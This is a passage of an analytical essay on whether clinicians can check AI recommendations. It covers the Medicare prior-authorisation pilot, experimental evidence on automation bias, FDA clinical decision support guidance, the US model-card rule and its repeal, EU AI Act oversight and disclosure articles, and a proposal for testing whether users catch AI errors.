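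A second batch of records includes Medicare's letters to the companies. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) puts the batch at more than 800 pages. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson) reports that Medicare questioned four of the six companies. Medicare had learned that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters, and it cited blank or incomplete letters from Virtix Health in Washington state. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. But a decision without reasons gives the doctor who made the request nothing to compare with the patient's records.

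In the pilot, approval rates in Texas were about 62% at first submission and 84% after review by physicians at Cohere Health, the contractor there, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. These rates look like evidence that clinicians often overrule the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the machine did not approve. The arithmetic is correct. Of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those (58%) were approved after review.

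The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because the figures, reported by Washington Post Intelligence, don't show what the AI recommended for those 38 requests. According to an account in Medical Economics, Cohere's software sends requests it can't approve at once to review, which is different from recommending denial. Some may only have lacked paperwork, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to send. If the AI took no position on a request, the reviewer who approved it didn't overrule the AI. Nobody has independently decided which requests deserved approval either, so the figures can't show how often reviewers followed right advice or rejected wrong advice.

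It is unclear how much AI the pilot used. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told Medicare that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Think Global Health reports an engineer's claim that Medicare's own employees make the final decisions, which would leave the AI with little or no role. But Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

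Medicare defends its WISeR safeguards by saying that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) describes EFF's doubts about whether those reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. The minutes spent on each case and the share of the AI's proposed denials that reviewers rejected would be much better evidence than a signature on each denial, which can't show whether reviewers had that time and authority.

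### What doctors ask for and what they use

The bone-age radiologists wanted to know which bones the AI had used and how much weight it gave to each, because they considered some bones a better guide than others. One said they might disagree with an estimate based on the wrist. The algorithm behind their system could have supported a heat map, but the hospital had not installed one.

Such a map might have given them grounds to reject some estimates, although heat maps that highlighted bones did little to help clinicians in the pneumonia experiment. The lung radiologists had no explanation either. They instead needed a precise location, a detailed scan and the time to look.

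The complaints came from only one hospital, but doctors' preferences are an unreliable guide in experiments too. Participants in Kayser's trial preferred text to heat maps, although heat maps helped them more when the AI was wrong. Researchers still rely heavily on self-reports, which were the main measure in 41 of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust. Although clinicians can usefully report what they would open and understand, asking them is a poor way to learn what would help them catch an error.

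Regulators have required model documentation, but clinicians seldom consult it. According to Nonalgorithmic, certified US health-record software with predictive tools has had to offer users 31 items of information since January 2025, including the intended patients, known risks, training data and test results. The regulator is now dropping the rule, partly because clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care.

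A label may not help an expert with the case in front of her, even if she reads it. In published tests, the bone-age system agreed with radiologists more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. That figure is useful to a hospital choosing software, but the radiologist couldn't use it to determine whether the boy's bone age was closer to 8 or 10. In Allegheny County, a fault appeared while the system was in use, so a description written before the launch could not have mentioned it. Someone would have had to monitor the inputs and update the description.

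An audit of labels should therefore check whether they give error rates for groups of patients that a doctor can recognise, as well as counting completed fields. Outsiders have even less to audit in the Medicare pilot. EFF sued for records that included tests of accuracy and bias, and reports that little is known about the data used to train the systems.

### Responsibility and feedback

Someone who accepts bad advice in an experiment usually loses a few cents at most, but a doctor who accepts it at work may harm a patient and has to answer for it. One lung radiologist asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when "you're still responsible".

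Responsibility can make doctors treat a spot the AI marks differently from one it leaves unmarked. A breast radiologist said they couldn't skip a biopsy on a worrying spot because the AI had not marked it. Yet in the British screening experiment, experienced readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they read with it than when they read without it. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or the AI may influence them more than they realise, and interviews can't show which. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discuss accountability but rarely test its effects.

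Professionals also get less feedback than participants in an experiment could. One breast radiologist reviewed a patient whom a colleague had called back because of a spot the AI had not marked. The new images looked benign, which suggested the AI was right, but only long-term follow-up could confirm that. The child-welfare agency learns much less about the homes social workers don't visit than about the ones they do.

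Appeals reveal some wrong denials in the Medicare pilot. Senator Cantwell's office describes a man in Washington state with severe back pain whose claim the programme denied on 4 March. His provider appealed and won approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. Appeals don't reveal wrong denials when patients give up instead of appealing, or wrong approvals, which patients have no reason to appeal.

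Overreliance on AI produces errors that the doctor and the AI share, and doctors get the least feedback on these. If a radiologist suspects cancer and the AI doesn't flag it, she orders a biopsy and finds out whether she was right. If both miss the cancer, nobody orders a biopsy, and the mistake may stay hidden until the patient has symptoms. To measure overreliance, a hospital would have to follow up a random sample of the cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed, as well as those in which they disagreed.

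## What the law requires to be disclosed, and whether it helps

In the United States, some medical software escapes regulation as a medical device, partly because it lets a clinician check its recommendations. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the Act's four criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. To qualify, software must:

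1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
2. work from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement
4. aim to let her "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them

Under the first criterion, software that reads mammograms, chest X-rays or photographs of moles is not exempt, but most of the medical experiments tested software of this kind. We therefore have to judge exempt software, which works from records and guidelines, largely by analogy with those experiments.

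The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends. Software can meet it even if clinicians seldom review anything.

### What the FDA recommends under Criterion 4

The FDA recommends that developers disclose four kinds of information. The recommendations aren't binding, and a developer can use another approach that lets the professional review the basis for the AI's recommendation.

The first disclosure is the software's purpose, including its intended users and patients. A doctor can use this to notice that a tool for adults has produced a recommendation for a child. No experiment in the reviews tested this check, but it's quick and has an obvious use.

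The second disclosure is the medical information the software needs, with instructions on how to obtain it and what quality it must have. The information argument supports this disclosure, because a doctor often knows something about the patient that the record omits or gets wrong. She can correct a wrong input without understanding the algorithm.

The third disclosure is a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm. It should cover the general method, the data used and the results of any validation studies. The method is the least useful of these to a doctor with one patient, because knowing that a developer used machine learning instead of an expert panel doesn't help her decide which recommendations to accept.

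The data and test results can at least show her where to be careful. The FDA wants doctors to see which groups of patients the developer didn't test, or where performance varied widely. For the 84-year-old with suspected pneumonia, an error rate for her age group would be more useful than a count of similar patients in the training data. But people don't always act on such figures. When Cabrera and colleagues gave online workers notes about an AI's weaknesses, the notes clearly helped in only one of six difficult groups.

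The fourth is information about the particular patient, including what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input. Software can disclose that data is missing only if it can recognise the gap. Such a disclosure might have helped the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, whose software lost part of some families' histories, but the faulty queries returned zeros. Software that treats a zero as a real answer will report that a family has no history instead of reporting that the history is missing.

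### Urgent decisions and busy doctors

FDA says software for urgent decisions doesn't meet Criterion 4 because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly, which fits the cost-benefit model of checking.

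The exclusion depends on how urgent the patient's condition is, but a doctor can be short of time for other reasons. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed spent under three minutes on each patient, although few of those patients needed an immediate decision. In its examples of exempt software, FDA simply states that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". That time depends on her employer, and a developer can't guarantee it.

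Criterion 3 allows software to offer a ranked list of options, on the assumption that a list leaves the choice to the clinician. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rejected a wrong diagnosis far less often when it headed a ranked list than when it appeared alone. The list itself may not have caused the difference, but the result does not support the idea that a list protects independent judgement.

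The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That is sensible when the alternatives are plainly wrong. In harder cases, the doctor may need to check whether only one option is appropriate.

### The kidney-disease example

One of FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage renal disease, or kidney failure. The software takes the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and compares them with practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and reports any expected information it couldn't find.

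Suppose the software lists peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter. The guideline advises against this treatment for patients with extensive abdominal scarring, and the software reports that the record mentions none. The doctor can check the recommendation in three steps:

1. She opens the guideline and confirms that the rule is there.
2. She compares the facts the software used with what she knows about the patient.
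3. She remembers that he had several abdominal operations abroad, examines him, and rejects the option.

This check is independent because she bases her judgment on the guideline and the patient. It also takes much less work than searching the guideline herself. But she can more easily confirm that each listed treatment fits the rules than notice that a suitable one is missing. The guideline may also be a poor fit for her patient if he has several other illnesses.

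Two more examples show how much weight FDA gives to source documents. Software that ranks cancer drugs by their results in clinical studies can be exempt because it supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device because it neither supplies the full reports nor identifies the closest matches.

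The full reports matter because a summary or citation may not support the claim beside it. But a busy psychiatrist won't read 20 reports. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues had only two documents per claim, and many skipped one when they also had an explanation. Pointing to the closest study therefore probably makes the check practical, and FDA recommends putting the most useful information first to avoid overload.

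### When every item is present and checking is still hard

In FDA's more troubling mammogram example, software reads a woman's medical record and her radiologist's report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. FDA classes it as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the mix of patients in the development and validation data, or the key variables behind each recommendation.

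If the developer adds all three, the doctor can correct a wrong entry for breast density and see whether the women in the data resemble her patients. The key variables are a simple kind of feature attribution. She might learn from them that density and family history counted most towards an ultrasound recommendation, but not whether a woman with that density and family history needs an ultrasound. With the kidney software she could check a guideline for that, but this recommendation is based only on a pattern in 100,000 cases that she can't see.

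FDA's list of failings suggests that these additions might be enough, though FDA doesn't say so. If they are, the exemption would cover software that a doctor can read about but can't check, as well as software that she can check.

In its only sentence on testing the disclosures with users, the guidance states that developers may "in some cases" need to perform usability testing. Such a test could show whether clinicians find and understand the information. But it need not include wrong recommendations, so a developer could run one without learning whether clinicians would reject them.

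The guidance also gives no example of a language model writing its own justification, the disclosure that most often increased agreement in the experiments. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in August, after issuing the guidance, the agency published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and potential benefits of generative AI.

### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

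A separate US regime covers electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but in 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having certified software, according to survey data the agency published in the Federal Register (2025).

Since January 2025, certified software with predictive tools has had to offer 31 items of information, called "source attributes" or a model card. They include the tool's intended patients, known risks, training data and test results, as well as who built it, who paid for it and the plan for maintaining it. The definition of a predictive tool is broad, and Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) concludes that it will probably cover language models that health record developers supply to support decisions.

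Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the original aim was to help users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Those criteria apply to the tool as a whole, not to its alert about one patient. Developers could also link to the attributes instead of putting them next to a recommendation, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

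ONC is removing the requirement. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October. The main provisions take effect on 28 December, according to GAO's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so developers must still provide the attributes until then.

The agency had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. It removed only 14, but it still abolished model cards. It also dropped a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that this ends federal certification audits of how developers monitor model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or records change.

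Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. At the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The government expects to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost.

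A large majority of commenters opposed removing the label. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital teams that buy, govern and monitor software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

ONC's first reason is fair about clinicians, but their low use of the cards isn't evidence that hospitals rarely use them. To measure hospital use, the agency would have needed to count how often hospital committees consulted the cards before buying a tool and how often a card changed their decision. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed abolishing it, which left little time for evidence of benefit to appear.

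The third reason leaves a gap because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, many tools inside health records fall outside FDA's device review. Some may do so because their developers rely on Criterion 4. FDA's recommendations under that criterion cover much of the same information as the model card, so some of it should still be disclosed. But that disclosure will depend on nonbinding guidance for software that the agency doesn't have to clear before sale.

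Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places its main disclosure duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems for assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 13, a provider must give the organisation that uses the system instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also cover, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people and information about its training data, and, where applicable, any technical means of explaining an output. The qualifiers "where appropriate" and "where applicable" leave providers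 considerable room to decide what to disclose.

Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article is right to name this danger, but awareness is a weak remedy. When Li and colleagues warned people that an AI's confidence scores were unreliable, the people rejected more good advice and did no better overall.

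Most of Article 14 requires only that people have the means to check a system's output, but the Act requires an actual check for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The two people might still make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested name.

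Articles 13 and 14 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On either timetable, the articles do not yet apply to medical devices.

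If an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 lets that person ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The list includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so most patients couldn't use Article 86 to ask how software contributed to a diagnosis. The article's own start date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much effect the right has until those rules apply.

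### A mobile phone contract in Austria

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

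The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she can see.

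The court suggests a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the company tells her that she would have passed if her recorded income had been €300 a month higher. She knows her own income, so if the entry is wrong, she can spot the error immediately and has good grounds to contest the decision. If the entry is correct, she learns only where the threshold lies. A doctor or loan officer reading the same explanation might not know the true figure.

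Lee and Chew's experiment is another reason for caution about professionals, because counterfactual explanations led the therapists in it to reject right and wrong advice almost equally.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rule by having an employee sign off on each decision if that employee nearly always agrees with the score.

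### The disclosures compared

The table lists the main disclosures under the FDA guidance, the US rule on health records, the AI Act and European data-protection law, plus two disclosures that none of them specifically requires. "Source attributes" means the US requirement that ends on 28 December 2026.

| Disclosure | Who requires or recommends it | What it lets an expert check | Strength of evidence that it helps catch errors |
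|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | FDA guidance, source attributes, AI Act | Whether the system suits this patient | Untested, but the check is simple |
| Inputs used and inputs missing | FDA guidance; AI Act in part | Whether the system had the right facts | Weak but favourable: reasoning, and observation in Allegheny County |
| General method | FDA guidance; data-protection law for some decisions | Very little about one recommendation | No direct test, and theory predicts little benefit |
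| Training-data summary | FDA guidance, source attributes; AI Act where appropriate | Whether the data included similar patients | No test of whether professionals catch more errors |
| Error rates by patient group | FDA guidance and source attributes in part; AI Act where appropriate | Which recommendations need a closer look | Modest: clear help in one of six difficult groups |
| Key variables or heat map | FDA's mammogram example; AI Act in part | Whether the system used an irrelevant or wrong input, or where to look | Mixed: large gains with circuit boards, little or none in most medical trials |
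| Change that would alter the result | One acceptable form under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Whether a doubtful fact decided the outcome | Weak: one small trial, mostly lower deference |
| Guidelines or studies | FDA guidance | Whether the source supports the recommendation | Promising, but no trial with busy professionals |
| Confidence score | Not specifically required | Which cases to examine first | Many trials: strong effect on deference, mixed effect on catching errors |
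| Written reasoning by a language model | Not specifically required | Any fact or source it cites | Several trials: more agreement, no reliable gain in catching errors |

Regulators mostly require descriptions of a system's purpose, data and performance, which researchers have hardly tested. Researchers have instead repeatedly tested heat maps, confidence scores and written reasoning. The poor results for heat maps therefore don't prove that the legally required disclosures fail, but they do show that a disclosure can sound useful and please its readers without helping them catch errors.

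### One patient or a thousand

Many of the disclosures these laws require are of little use to a doctor treating one patient but valuable to an organisation that handles thousands. For example, knowing that a drug company funded a tool gives a doctor no grounds to reject a particular sepsis alert, but a hospital might reasonably ask for independent tests of the tool.

A hospital can use a developer's performance figures to check whether a system is working as well as reported. Suppose a developer reports that its system is right 92% of the time. A year later, the hospital takes a random sample of 200 recommendations, establishes the true answers, and finds that 168 were right, or 84%. If the system were still 92% accurate, a result that poor would turn up in fewer than one review in a thousand, so the hospital has good reason to suspend the system or investigate.

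A doctor who receives ten recommendations a month could hardly notice the same decline. She would expect 0.8 errors a month at 92% accuracy and 1.6 at 84%, and she wouldn't learn about all of them. The hospital would also find the decline harder to notice without the developer's accuracy figure, because it couldn't tell whether the system had always been 84% accurate.

Auditors and regulators need logs of what the system recommended and what the professional did, linked to later outcomes, so that they can calculate how often professionals followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. These records would not help the doctor during the appointment, and showing them to her would give her more to read.

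A sensible disclosure rule would therefore specify who should receive each item. The doctor should get the inputs, the missing data, a link to the decisive passage of the source, and a warning when the patient belongs to a group for which the tool has a high error rate. The hospital should get the full model card to help it evaluate the tool. The health sector seems to want help with evaluating AI tools. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that it asked the US health department for this help.

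### Requiring proof that users catch errors

Regulators could require test results instead of a list of disclosures. A developer who claims that clinicians can check its software would have to show that they do, in a test that includes some of the software's own wrong recommendations. The developer would report both how often clinicians followed correct recommendations and how often they rejected wrong ones, so that it couldn't pass if clinicians simply rejected everything.

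A basic version need not be very expensive. Suppose the standard is that clinicians must reject more than half of wrong recommendations, and they actually reject 60%. A developer would need about 150 judgements of wrong advice to have an 80% chance of passing. If each clinician reviews 60 cases, 12 of them wrong, the test would need 13 clinicians, who would spend 39 hours in total at three minutes a case. Judgements by the same clinician tend to be alike, which might double both the number of clinicians and the total hours.

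This version would not show that the disclosures helped, because experienced clinicians might reject the same advice without them. The developer would also need a group that sees only the recommendation. Detecting an increase from 60% to 70% would then take about 60 clinicians, or perhaps 120 after the same adjustment. That would be a serious expense for a small company, especially if it has to repeat the test whenever an update changes the software's errors. A public bank of test cases could reduce the cost, but only for common tasks, and developers might design their software around those cases.

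A developer choosing the errors would prefer obvious ones, such as a drug for the wrong disease, which clinicians catch easily. An outside body should therefore draw them at random from the software's actual errors. If the software is right 98% of the time, collecting 12 errors would take about 600 cases with known answers.

Clinicians would probably do better in a test than in daily work, because they know that someone is watching and they see errors more often. A pass would show that clinicians can catch the errors when they try, but a hospital would still have to audit real cases to see whether they do. A failure would be more informative, since clinicians who miss errors under favourable conditions are unlikely to catch more in daily work.

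The most serious objection is that the test could penalise better software:

| | Errors per 100 cases | Clinicians catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 |
| System B | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 |

Patients are safer with System B even though it would fail a standard of 50%, so rejecting it because nobody can check it would harm them. Such cases are likely to become common, because as AI improves, it will stop making the mistakes that clinicians easily spot.

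The objection is sound if regulators apply the test to all medical AI, but much weaker if they apply it only to software whose exemption depends on the clinician's check. System B could still reach patients as a regulated device, based on evidence of its own accuracy. Its developer just couldn't avoid that scrutiny by citing a human check that catches one error in five.

The narrower rule might need new legislation. The Cures Act refers to what software is intended to do, so a developer could argue that software designed in good faith for review meets Criterion 4, regardless of what clinicians do with it. FDA could make a smaller change under current law by recommending that usability tests include wrong recommendations and that developers publish both rates.
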